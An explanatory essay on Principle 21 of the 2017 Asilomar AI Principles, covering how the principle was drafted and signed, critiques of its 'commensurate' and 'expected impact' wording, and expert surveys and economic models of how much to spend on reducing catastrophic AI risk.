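# Principle 21 of the Asilomar AI Principles: matching mitigation to the expected impact of AI risks

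## The wording, drafting and signing of Principle 21

Principle 21 is one of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, guidelines for AI research and policy that the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit organisation, published in January 2017. It addresses how much effort should go into reducing the risks of AI. The principles are named after the Asilomar conference grounds in Pacific Grove, California, where some 160 researchers, executives, lawyers, economists and philosophers had met earlier that month to settle the list. More than 5,700 people have signed it and the California legislature endorsed it in 2018, but it has never had the force of law.

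Principle 21, labeled "Risks" in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), is a single sentence: "Risks posed by AI systems, especially catastrophic or existential risks ..."

FLI attached no definitions to the principle, so readers have to supply their own. An existential risk usually means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm from which humanity could recover, though the principle sets no threshold for when a large harm counts as catastrophic. Mitigation covers any measure that lowers the probability of a harm or its size. "Commensurate" means in proportion, here to the "expected impact" of the risk. People who study risk calculate expected impact by multiplying the probability of a harm by its size, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that would kill a million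 people has an expected toll of a thousand lives. In everyday English, the expected impact of something is whatever people foresee it doing, and the principle makes sense with either meaning.

Principle 21 covers risks of every severity. The word "especially" emphasizes the gravest risks without excluding the rest, and the drafters wrote "AI systems", not "advanced AI". The principle therefore applies to a program that gives judges biased advice on sentencing as well as to a future superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human. The drafters did not specify who must do the planning and mitigating, although they named "Teams developing AI systems" in Principle 5 and "Designers and builders" in Principle 9.

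Principle 21 is the third of five principles in "Longer-term Issues" (19 to 23), the last of the list's three groups. Principle 19 warns against strong assumptions about how capable AI can become. Principle 22 calls for strict safety and control measures on systems that improve or copy themselves, and Principle 23 reserves superintelligence for the benefit of all humanity. Principle 20 is the most similar to Principle 21 and also uses the word "commensurate", saying that people should plan for and manage advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources". Principle 20 bases the level of care on the size of the change that advanced AI could bring, good or bad, while Principle 21 bases mitigation on the expected impact of the risks.

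Nineteen of the 23 principles use the verb "should". Only Principles 13 (on personal data and liberty), 21 and 22 use "must", and Principle 9, on the responsibility of AI's designers, uses neither. FLI does not explain the choice. It may be a deliberate ranking, with 21 and 22 as requirements and the principles around them as advice, but in a planned ranking it would be odd for Principle 6, under which AI systems are to be safe and secure, to have only a "should".

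### From a long list to 23 principles

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) dates from 2014. Its founders include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, and Viktoriya Krakovna of the AI company DeepMind (Blue and Hogan, *Getting democracy wrong*, 2024). Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015, GeekWire reported. After a first AI conference in Puerto Rico that year, FLI produced two open letters, one on beneficial AI and one on autonomous weapons. In the *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), the organisers presented the Asilomar meeting as the next step. Biologists had met at Asilomar in 1975 to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genetic material from one organism into another.

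The conference ran from 5 to 8 January 2017, straight after a workshop for researchers who held FLI grants. Published attendance figures range from just over 100 to the "over 1000 participants" given by Blue and Hogan. On the conference page, *Beneficial AI 2017*, Ariel Conn (2017), one of the local organisers, lists 141 people in the group photograph, one of them unidentified, and 16 more who missed it, for a total of 157. The list omits Demis Hassabis, who then ran DeepMind, and the computer scientist Rao Kambhampati, though both appear in the programme. A fair estimate is about 160, including FLI's own staff.

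According to *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the organisers began drafting the principles before the meeting in California. They read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, compiled a long list of opinions on how to manage the technology, and used the overlaps to reduce it to a set of principles. They then surveyed the people who were coming, took in suggestions for changes and additions, and brought a heavily revised list to the meeting. Small breakout groups there went through the principles and wrote detailed feedback. They added several new principles, improved some of the old ones, and in several cases produced competing versions of the same principle. FLI then surveyed all the attendees on every version. Each of the 23 final principles had the support of at least 90% of the participants.

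Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who attended the conference, thought the first of these steps was the valuable one. Asked why he had signed, he compared the list to a meta-analysis, because FLI had consolidated separate proposals from Stanford, the engineers' association IEEE and the White House (Conn, 2017, *Patrick Lin Interview*).

Ninety per cent is a high threshold, but if all 160 people answered the survey, 16 of them could have rejected any given principle, and those 16 could have been different people each time. FLI gives neither the number of people who answered nor the result for any single principle, so Principle 21 may have passed unanimously or only just.

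A rule like this also favours wording that people with different views can accept. Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist and philosopher who took part, said in *Joshua Greene Interview* (Conn, 2017) that the principles had to be general enough for some kind of agreement without being "completely empty". Aguirre told Gizmodo that he hoped people would interpret Principle 1, on "beneficial intelligence", in many ways. Similar breadth may have helped "expected impact" pass the vote, since people could support it whether or not they multiply probabilities.

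That is a guess, and there is too little evidence to test it. No earlier draft of Principle 21 appears to be public, so nobody outside the process can tell whether the principle was on the organisers' first list or came out of a breakout group, whether there were alternatives to it, or when "must" was added.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who attended the conference, described the debate in his Slate Star Codex report, *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI*. He recalls that each table discussed the principles over lunch, could propose changes to the wording and decided which ones to support. He thought most of the principles were "generic platitudes" and found it hilarious to watch brilliant people argue over them. Some guests rolled their eyes at the project, while others became emotionally invested. The discussion at his own table went smoothly thanks to its moderator, a Harvard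 professor whom the online profile *Josh Greene* identifies as Greene. According to Alexander's girlfriend, people at other tables "did everything short of come to blows".

Alexander heard about the other tables secondhand, and he was writing partly to amuse. Still, his account is consistent with FLI's. FLI describes the procedure, and Alexander describes his experience of part of it. Gizmodo also reported that discussions were often contentious before the attendees reached a high level of consensus. Neither FLI nor Alexander says who argued for what, because the organisers discouraged guests from reporting one another's remarks.

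Elsewhere in his post, Alexander thought the conference had done a great job of making it common knowledge that everyone valued research on aligning AI with human goals, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". He was describing the mood of the whole meeting, not the survey. But if he was right, some of the support behind the 90% figure for a principle on catastrophic and existential risks may have come from people who went along with the other attendees.

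### Who signed, and what a signature means

The principles were public by January 2017, when GeekWire reported that more than 800 people had signed them. The number had passed 1,500 by 31 January, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017), and on 2 February FLI's newsletter invited readers to join the "thousands" who had already signed. FLI's page with the principles is dated 11 August 2017, and the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab repeats that date in its copy, but it presumably belongs to a later version of the page.

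The principles have now been signed by 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others, for a total of 5,720. An older tally of 1,200 researchers and 2,342 others still appears further down the same page. Researchers made up about 38% of signatories (880 of nearly 2,300) when Gizmodo reported on the list in early 2017, and they now make up 31%.

Several of the signatories ran AI companies or went on to do so. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) lists as signatories Musk, who founded the AI company xAI in 2023, and Hassabis. It also lists the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Jeff Dean of Google, Tom Gruber of Apple, the physicist Stephen Hawking and Anthony Romero, the head of the American Civil Liberties Union. Dario Amodei signed while at OpenAI and later became chief executive of Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder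 of OpenAI who later started Safe Superintelligence, and Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, also signed.

Each signature covers all 23 principles, and people signed with reservations, so these names do not necessarily show support for Principle 21 in particular. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told FLI that he agreed with Principle 19 as a scientist but was bothered by it, because he took it to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He thought job losses and terrorist misuse of AI were much more pressing. Lin signed despite doubts about the word "commensurate" in Principle 21.

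Signing the principles does not bind anyone. Greene told Conn that they were "not legally binding", and FLI wrote in 2018 that they set up no enforceable policies or regulations. Gizmodo pointed out that there was no provision for enforcing or updating them, so a developer could violate any of them without consequences. Lin replied that norms work without legal force. He told Gizmodo that the United States had never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines but complied with it anyway, because breaking so strong a norm would harm the country politically and economically. Greene argued that because nobody in 2017 knew which company or country would end up with the most powerful AI, people could agree on rules before any of them had a strong selfish reason to break them. Both arguments depend on the norm being clear enough for others to notice a breach. Breaches of Principle 21 would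 be harder to notice than breaches of a landmine ban, because an outsider would first have to work out how much mitigation was commensurate with the expected impact.

### The case against an invitation-only meeting

Gwendolyn Blue and Mél Hogan, two Canadian academics, object mainly to how FLI produced the principles. They compare the 2017 meeting with the one in 1975, where about 140 scientists, most of them molecular biologists, dealt with laboratory hazards they understood well. Critics said even that model let experts decide what was at stake and left the public to defer to them. Participants at a follow-up meeting in 2000, including many organisers of the original conferences, concluded that the model no longer suited a field with strong commercial interests. Blue and Hogan think FLI revived it in worse conditions. They accuse FLI of using the conference to promote longtermism, which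 gives great moral weight to the distant future and so to preventing existential risks. They also accuse it of shutting out the public and strengthening industry's control over how societies govern AI.

The evidence on the first charge is mixed. Blue and Hogan write that the conference focused on existential risk and "doomsday speculations". In the programme, two of the five half-day sessions, both on the Saturday, dealt with human-level AI and superintelligence, while the others covered recent progress in the field, jobs and incomes, and law and ethics. Eighteen of the 23 principles fall outside the longer-term group, including demands on privacy and on the use of AI in courts. But even Alexander, who sympathised with the organisers, saw the meeting as a "wildly successful" effort to make research on AI safety respectable, with an afternoon on superintelligence placed between topics that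 nobody would be embarrassed to discuss. FLI therefore did have an agenda, although the conference was broader than its critics allow. Principle 21 is similarly broad, covering every risk from AI, including harms that existing systems already cause, but it also singles out catastrophic and existential risks.

The charge about the public is harder to answer. In its short, undated profile *Asilomar AI Principles*, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) calls its conferences "invite-only" and defends them as a way for experts to improve common understanding. FLI did ask everyone for comments once the list was out, and its *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* collects articles and interviews on the individual principles. It had said that it hoped the list would serve as "material for vigorous discussion" and as a set of "aspirational goals", a modest claim that fits with inviting debate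 afterwards. But the text was final by then, so members of the public could discuss or sign it but not amend it.

The organisers looked well beyond computer science for guests, but mainly for prominent people. Blue and Hogan overstate how narrow the guest list was. They name Meredith Whittaker among the leading critics of AI who were conspicuously absent, but she is in the group photograph, and Kate Crawford, another prominent critic, spoke on the panel about AI and law. The policy panel included Romero of the ACLU, Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch and Irakli Beridze, from a United Nations institute on crime and justice. Lin singled out Romero and the economist Jeffrey Sachs as people who did not usually take part in conversations about AI. The other five critics Blue and Hogan name, among them Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, are missing from FLI's guest list. Alexander noted that the guests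 were mostly American and European, with few contacts among Chinese or Russian researchers.

Industry played a large part in the meeting. Musk and Tallinn were among the sponsors. Three of the seven members of the scientific organising committee worked at Microsoft, Google or IBM, and the guests included Larry Page and Eric Schmidt of Google and Sam Altman of OpenAI. FLI was open about this. Aguirre told Gizmodo that the aim was to involve a very diverse set of people while grounding the process in the knowledge of "the AI developers who really understand what systems are being developed". This does not prove that the companies got the text they wanted, and Blue and Hogan do not show that any government held back from regulating because the principles existed. But their worry about self-regulation does apply to Principle 21, because the drafters appointed nobody to judge whether a company's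 efforts are commensurate with the risks it creates. Until someone else takes on that job, the company makes that judgement itself.

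## What signatories and critics took the wording to require

FLI published a weekly series of articles discussing its principles one at a time. For the article on Principle 21, *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?*, Conn (2017) asked six AI researchers and philosophers about the principle. None rejected it, but Patrick Lin and Nate Soares both thought the wording was too vague.

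Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville and Bart Selman of Cornell University argued that even a small probability of a vast harm deserves serious effort. Selman was "quite certain" that the probability is "not zero", though he thought only part of the AI community needed to work on it. Yampolskiy added that nothing could matter more than avoiding human extinction. Principle 21 doesn't go that far, because a rule of proportion allows a smaller but more likely harm to come first. Anca Dragan of Berkeley named the more immediate risk that people specify objectives and constraints for AI agents badly, so the agents find solutions that nobody had in mind.

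Dan Weld was "happy to endorse" the principle but was uneasy because he thought it implied that AI has a significant probability of posing an existential risk. The wording does not strictly need that premise, since a low enough probability would make both the expected impact and the required effort small. Weld worried more about narrow systems, which perform a single kind of task. He thought the immediate danger depended less on a system's intelligence than on its autonomy, meaning what it has the power to do and what constrains it. He pointed out that an automated trading system had lost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes, while DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, a far more intelligent system, had hurt no one. Principle 21 already covers accidents like Knight Capital's, but Weld was concerned that work on superhuman AI, which he supported, might distract people from them.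 Lin and Soares gave reasons to doubt that the principle helps people divide their attention among risks, as a principle about proportion should.

### Probability, damage or their product

Lin asked whether effort should be commensurate with the probability of the harm, the level of damage, or the "expected utility", which here amounts to the product of the first two.

The choice can reverse which risk deserves more effort. Suppose one AI hazard is an accident with a 10% chance of killing 1,000 people, and another is Lin's example, a catastrophe that affects everyone in the world but has a probability of 0.000001%, or one in 100 million. Suppose also that the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive. If effort is proportional to probability, the accident deserves ten million times as much as the catastrophe. If effort is proportional to damage, the catastrophe deserves eight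 million times as much as the accident. If effort is proportional to the product of probability and damage, the two hazards deserve about the same amount, because the expected toll is 100 deaths for the accident and 80 for the catastrophe.

Lin worried most about multiplying probability by harm. With a catastrophe on this scale, he said, "these large numbers are going to break the formula every time", so a remote risk would receive more effort than it deserved. His own figure of eighty expected deaths does not support this if only living people are counted. More people than that die on the world's roads in an hour, so a planner who followed the formula would give Lin's catastrophe a modest budget, which seems about right.

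The result changes if future people count as well. In 2013 the philosopher Nick Bostrom put the number of lives that extinction could prevent at 10^16 or more, assuming that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. With a probability of one in a hundred million, Lin's remote catastrophe then has an expected toll of 100 million lives and outweighs the accident by a million to one. To bring that toll back down to 80, someone would have to show that the probability was about eight in a quadrillion, and nobody can estimate a probability that finely. Philosophers use the term fanaticism for this problem, in which a tiny chance of an enormous outcome determines every decision.

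So the problem Lin feared depends on whose lives count, which Principle 21 does not specify. The word "existential" gives some reason to include future people, since someone who counted only the living would see little difference between extinction and a disaster that killed 7 billion. Blue and Hogan, who describe FLI as a promoter of longtermism, would presumably expect its organisers to count the distant future. But the thousands of people who signed the principles did not thereby agree to count it. Yampolskiy's phrase, "all the people it will affect", is compatible with either view.

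A planner could keep the formula and avoid the problem by giving future lives less weight, or by ignoring any probability below some cut-off, say one in a million. Both remedies require a number that Principle 21 does not supply, and they matter only for remote risks. At a probability of 1%, the expected toll among living people alone is 80 million, which is enough to make the case for a very large effort without counting future generations. Most published estimates for advanced AI are closer to 1% than to Lin's figure.

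Lin had a more general doubt about calculations of this kind. In the interview that Conn published in April 2017, he said that weighing pros and cons often makes sense, both in public policy and in everyday choices. But he said it could also justify torturing a few people if that made everyone else happier, and that it does not easily account for rights and duties. He thought it especially appealed to engineers because they are "very numbers-oriented". Lin was talking about Principles 1 and 14, on beneficial intelligence and shared benefit, but the point also applies to Principle 21. A program that gives judges biased advice might wrong a few hundred defendants, a tiny harm compared with any existential risk. If those defendants have a right to a fair sentence, a larger danger elsewhere does not reduce the effort owed to them.

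### "Expected" in translation

Soares and Yampolskiy seem to have taken "expected impact" in its technical sense of probability times harm, while Lin treated that as one of several possible meanings. Translators could not always keep the ambiguity. Korean and Chinese both have a separate mathematical term for an expected value (*gidaetgap* and *qiwangzhi*), so a translator who wanted the technical sense could have indicated it with that term.

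The Future of Life Institute offers the principles in Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and Russian. *아실로마 인공지능 원칙(2017.1)*, by the Korean lawyer 최 (Choi Ju-seon), reproduces a Korean version that appears to be the institute's. In it, planning and mitigation must fit the "anticipated" impact. The translator kept the proportionality but used an ordinary word for what people think will happen.

A Chinese version differs more. In a bilingual copy of the Future of Life Institute list on a Shanghai Jiao Tong University website, which may or may not be the institute's own translation, Principle 21 calls for targeted planning and for efforts to reduce the "foreseeable" impact. It seems to have no equivalent of "commensurate", unless "targeted" is meant to convey that. The translator did use a suitable word in Principle 20, which calls for "corresponding" care and resources.

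This omission is more likely to reflect carelessness than a considered view of risk. The same translator also mistranslated Principle 19, turning a warning against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI into a warning against assumptions that are too high.

Still, the difference between the words has practical consequences. In the everyday sense of "expected", nobody expects a one-in-100-million catastrophe, so there is no expected impact for mitigation to match. In the technical sense, the same catastrophe has an expected toll of 80 deaths. "Foreseeable" is broader than the everyday "expected", since a careful person can foresee many harms that will probably never happen. A Chinese reader of this version could reasonably conclude that developers must reduce all of those harms, with no limit on the effort required.

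### Effort in proportion to its usefulness

Soares was then the executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley research group that studies the dangers of advanced AI. His objection would apply even if everyone agreed on how to calculate the expected impact. He told Conn that attention to a risk should be "proportional to the expected usefulness of the attention", not to the size of the risk. A smaller risk sometimes deserves more attention because people cannot make much progress on the larger one. This consideration is usually called tractability, meaning how much a risk falls for each further unit of effort.

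Suppose one risk has an expected toll of 1,000 lives and another a toll of 100. The next $1 million could remove 0.1% of the larger risk, saving one life, or 5% of the smaller risk, saving five. The money should go to the smaller risk. Dividing it ten to one, in proportion to the expected tolls, would save about 1.4 lives, assuming that the lives saved from each risk are proportional to the money spent on it.

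Soares's rule is also not quite right if taken literally. Spending in proportion to usefulness would put five-sixths of the million into the smaller risk and one-sixth into the larger, saving about 4.3 lives. The best policy is to spend each additional dollar where it averts the most harm. As the easy measures run out, the returns on the favoured risk fall until the next dollar does as much good elsewhere.

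Under one plausible assumption, this policy implies Principle 21. Suppose that spending *x* on a risk with expected loss *E* averts a loss of *a*·*E*·ln(*x*), where *a* is tractability. Each doubling of spending then averts the same share of the expected loss. The benefit of one more dollar is the slope of this curve, *a*·*E*/*x*. A fixed budget averts the most loss when this slope is equal for every risk, because otherwise moving a dollar from one risk to another would avert more. If *a* is the same for all risks, *E*/*x* must be too, so the best *x* is proportional to *E*. With $11 million for the two risks above, the planner should spend $10 million on the larger one and $1 million on the smaller.

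Spending should also be proportional to the expected loss when there is no fixed budget. A society willing to pay *v* dollars to save a life should keep spending until the last dollar buys a dollar's worth of safety, which happens when *x* equals *v*·*a*·*E*.

The result depends on *a* being equal. If the smaller risk were ten times as tractable as the larger one, the two should get equal budgets. The logarithmic curve also fails at the extremes, because it lets the loss averted grow without limit and exceed *E*. So proportional spending is a poor rule for people who can tell which risks will be easier to reduce, but a sensible default for those who cannot, which arguably included anyone thinking about superintelligence in 2017.

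Soares's objection is therefore correct about how to divide a budget, but it works less well as a rule for the people who create a risk. A company that had no idea how to make its system safe could say that mitigation was useless and that it therefore had little duty to reduce the risk. Soares had an answer to this in two further claims that he thought the principle left out. The first was that people should avoid actions with appreciable existential risk whenever possible. The second was that many methods of designing AI with superhuman abilities in learning, reasoning and planning, including the default ones, carry such a risk. For a developer who accepts both claims, the most tractable measure may be not to build the system.

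His institute has since moved in that direction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote for the institute's technical governance team, proposes that states halt dangerous advances in AI capabilities while keeping access to current, safe applications.

In 2017 Soares offered Conn a replacement with "more teeth" for Principle 21. In his version, machines that match or exceed human abilities to learn and plan across many domains pose "enormous global accident risks" if mishandled, so developing them calls for "extraordinary care". He also called for strong, collaborative and trusting relations between the parts of the AI research community, so that researchers do not feel pressure to rush or cut corners on safety and security.

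This version is more specific than the original about where the danger comes from and what to do about it. But it drops the harms of narrow systems, which were Weld's main worry, and focuses on accidents more than deliberate misuse. Its practical advice largely repeats Principles 4 and 5, on research culture and racing. Oddly, it omits tractability, which Soares had just called perhaps his biggest concern. An outsider also wouldn't find it much easier to tell whether a company had taken "extraordinary care" than whether its efforts were commensurate.

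### Efforts or success

Lin and Soares accepted that there is a right amount of mitigation. In *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Federation of German Scientists, Bartosch, Bauberger and colleagues (2018) rejected that idea for the gravest risks. They called the Asilomar AI Principles an excellent starting point for discussion but no basis for setting absolute limits on the technology.

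Their first complaint about Principle 21 was that it requires only "efforts", which can be commensurate with a risk and still fail. If AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone and commensurate efforts cut this to 5%, developers would have complied with the principle, but the expected death toll would still be 400 million.

Their second, more radical complaint appears in a footnote. They argued that any non-negligible risk of AI causing catastrophic or existentially threatening events must immediately trigger "all necessary measures to avert danger", rather than planning and mitigation. They preferred the wording of Principle 22, on self-improving AI, which has no proportionality requirement, though they regretted that it left out the possibility of a ban.

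This position rests on the precautionary principle, a part of EU law that allows authorities to take protective measures against a serious hazard before they know its probability. Wang (2026), in *The Ethical Principle of Risk Governance*, also treats it as an important principle for uncertain risks. Bartosch and colleagues also drew on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who thought that decision-makers should consider the possible bad consequences first. Malte Rehbein, one of those colleagues, had already applied the idea to how FLI chose its principles. In *Die „Asilomar AI Principles“ zu Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2018), he objected that FLI's 90% rule would let a small minority block a ban on autonomous weapons. Under a precautionary rule, 90% of people would instead have to approve of such weapons before anyone could use them.

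The case for weighing costs and benefits starts from the word "negligible". Someone has to decide which risks are negligible, and the obvious way is to consider how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, which is the calculation the German authors wanted to avoid. Their rule could also treat nearly identical risks very differently. If the threshold were one in a million, the rule would require every necessary measure for a risk just above it and might require none for a risk just below it.

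Measures to avert a danger have drawbacks and risks of their own. A ban on advanced AI would delay any medical advances the technology might bring, and could prevent its use against other dangers, such as pandemics. Bartosch and colleagues conceded that some people would ignore a ban for the sake of power, and that when one country gives up a technology, others sometimes take advantage. A ban could then leave development to the least careful. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected more generally that, because there are risks on every side, a strict precautionary principle can forbid both action and inaction. If AI and the lack of it each carried a non-negligible existential risk, the German rule would require people to avert both, and they would have to compare the two after all.

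The strongest point on the German side is that nobody can learn from an extinction. Cost-benefit analysis works well for car accidents because there are thousands of them to count, and a mistaken safety budget can be corrected the following year. An existential catastrophe provides no such data and no chance to correct the mistake. Bartosch and colleagues described the dangers of general AI as abstract, invisible and largely unknown, and multiplying an unknown probability by a vast harm produces a number that looks more reliable than it is. This is a good reason to leave a wide margin for error and to refuse some gambles even when the calculation favours them, though it does not show that cost is irrelevant.

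EU law also takes cost into account. The European Commission's 2000 communication on the precautionary principle, which the German paper cites as its legal guide, asks that measures be proportional to the chosen level of protection and that authorities examine the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting. The German paper's recommendations are milder than its footnote. They aim to prevent the dangers of AI or, where that is not possible or necessary, "to minimize them".

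Thierer (2023) takes these risks seriously but wants to head them off "as they develop", rather than through a red line or a calculation. His study for the American think tank R Street, *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, recommends continuous communication and coordination among countries, developers and professional bodies. Bartosch and colleagues feared that it might be too late to act once risks are developing, because developments can gain a momentum that no countermeasure can stop.

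In practice, the German demand and Principle 21 differ most when the probability is low but not negligible. At one in 100,000, the expected toll among living people is 80,000 deaths, which would justify a serious research programme but hardly the end of a whole technology. The German rule might still require a halt. At 10%, the expected toll is 800 million, and a halt could be the commensurate response. The word "mitigation" allows this, since not building a system is also a way of lowering the risk.

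## Estimating the risk and the spending that would match it

Applying Principle 21 requires estimating the risk from AI, working out how much is worth spending to reduce it, and comparing that with current spending. Researchers have recently published figures for each step, though neither of the two main studies mentions the principle. The idea behind it is also common outside AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, as advising organisations to allocate mitigation in proportion to expected harm.

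### A poll of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see the group's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. They recruited 272 participants in 37 countries through invitations, referrals, professional networks and a self-nomination form. Participants needed either two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk and governance. The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

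The researchers divided AI risk into 24 categories and asked experts to rate only those they knew about, so each category had between 34 and 163 raters. For each category they rated, experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a global collapse of democracy.

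Assuming first that governments and companies would add no new measures against AI risks, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The highest chance was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. Weapons and cyberattacks came next at 21%, and concentration of power was at 18%.

They then assumed "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The top two figures fell to 12% and concentration of power to 11%, while competition between developers dropped from almost 17% to 7%. Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10%. All 24 risks still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe.

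These percentages cannot be added together, since 24 risks of at least 5% would total at least 120%, which is impossible for a probability. The categories overlap, since a bioweapon designed with AI could count as both a weapon and a dangerous capability, and one catastrophe could make another more likely. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the probability that at least one would happen. That probability would be about 12% with mitigation if the 24 risks were a single event under different names, and at least 71% if they were independent.

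Expected losses are easier to combine because they can be added even when the events are linked, as long as nobody counts the same loss twice. But the experts didn't estimate expected losses, and the catastrophic level is too broad for anyone to calculate them afterwards. American agencies typically value a life at about $10 million, so a million deaths would be a loss of $10 trillion. That is a hundred times the financial threshold of $100 billion, which a single severe hurricane can reach.

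The poll is good evidence of what specialists in AI risk believe, but weaker evidence of the true probabilities. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their participants had no track record as forecasters, that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have estimated probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for much larger catastrophes, such as 800 million deaths. The order of the top risks is also uncertain, because their margins of error overlap heavily.

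The results suggest that specialists expect sensible measures to cut the gravest risks by almost half. For Principle 21, the main gap is the cost of those measures, which the study did not estimate. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigation short and left out any budget, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies. The researchers also did not ask how tractable each risk was, which Soares thought should decide where attention goes.

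### How much safety is worth buying

The Stanford economist Charles I. Jones considers only extinction in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), and in his main calculation he counts only people already alive. This avoids Lin's worry about tiny probabilities of vast harms. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify much more government spending on catastrophic risks.

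Jones began by valuing a life at $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American GDP per head (about $85,000). If the danger lies 10 to 20 years away, people could reasonably pay 5–10% of their income every year to remove it. For comparison, he noted that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

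Safety spending might not remove the whole risk, so Jones built a model in which a typical person divides their income between consumption and mitigation for ten years. Extinction then either happens or doesn't, with a probability of

*δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*)*δ*₀ + *φδ*₀*e*^(−*αNx*)

Here *x* is what each of *N* people spends, *δ*₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, *φ* is the share of the risk that spending can remove, and *α* is how quickly spending removes that share. Jones set *δ*₀ at 1% and *φ* at one half. He chose *α* so that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk, lowering the total risk from 1% to 0.75%.

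The person should keep spending until the enjoyment lost with the last dollar equals the value of the expected future life it buys. In symbols, *u*′(*c*) = −*δ*′(*x*)*βV*, where *u*′(*c*) is the value of a little more consumption today, *V* is the value of the person's remaining life and *β* discounts the future. After accounting for ageing and discounting, Jones put the value of the life at stake at about 120 years of consumption. The best choice was to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would leave an extinction risk of 0.67%.

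He then changed one assumption at a time:

| Assumption (baseline value) | Lower value | Higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without mitigation (1%) | 0.5%: spend 8.3% of GDP | 2%: spend 23.2% |
| Share of risk that money can remove (50%) | 20%: spend 5.9% | 80%: spend 20.8% |
| Share of removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates (50%) | 20%: spend 7.2% | 80%: spend 12.5% |
| Value of a life ($10 million) | $5 million: spend 8.3% | $15 million: spend 20.2% |
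| Years until the danger (10) | 5 years: spend 16.9% | 20 years: spend 10.2% |

Giving weight to one future generation as large as the present population raised the share to 29.5%.

In Jones's model, more effective spending can call for a smaller budget. If spending a year's GDP would eliminate 80% of the removable risk instead of 50%, the best share of GDP to spend falls, because people can buy most of the available safety for less. The best budget also isn't proportional to the risk. Doubling the risk from 1% to 2% increases it by less than half, and at a risk of 0.1% it is zero. It is also zero if mitigation is one-fifth as effective as in the baseline. The model recommends spending nothing when the risk removed by the first dollar of mitigation is worth less than a dollar, whereas a strictly proportional reading of Principle 21 would still give a small risk a small budget.

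To allow for uncertainty about all these numbers, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from ranges he chose, including risks between 0% and 2%. The best share of GDP to spend on mitigation averaged 8.1% across the runs. It was at least 1% in 65% of them and zero in 33%. These percentages depend on the ranges, so they are not the probability that a given budget is right.

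The model also appears to contain an error. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, but it would lower the risk of extinction by only a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million. The likely cause is that Jones measured the value of a life in years of consumption but counted only one year's cost for ten years of mitigation.

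With the cost corrected, the best share of GDP to spend in the baseline becomes zero, and spending is worthwhile only if the initial risk is above about 2.4%. At a risk of 5%, the best share is about 8%. In a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, though not specifically for the next ten years. There is still a case for very large budgets, but only if the risk is higher than in Jones's baseline or mitigation is more effective.

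Early spending may well be more effective than Jones assumed, since people can start with the cheapest measures. In slides from August 2025, he described spending $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP, as straightforward to justify. That is about $300 per American, so with a life valued at $10 million, it would be worth spending if it reduced the risk of extinction by three in 100,000. His baseline implies that it would reduce the risk by only about one in 100,000, but nobody has measured the true figure.

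Other assumptions about effectiveness give much more hopeful results. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled an AI company that moves computing power from its customers to safety research, most of it early on. In the simulations, this cut a 75% chance of catastrophe to 51%, and a 25% chance to 14%. Customers lose some service as a result, a loss that would not appear in a budget for research grants.

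### What people spend now

Nobody publishes a full account of spending on AI safety, but there are reasonable figures for philanthropy. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list of 11 funders from the summer of 2026, adds up to about $550 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026, though many of its entries are best guesses and some money is counted twice.

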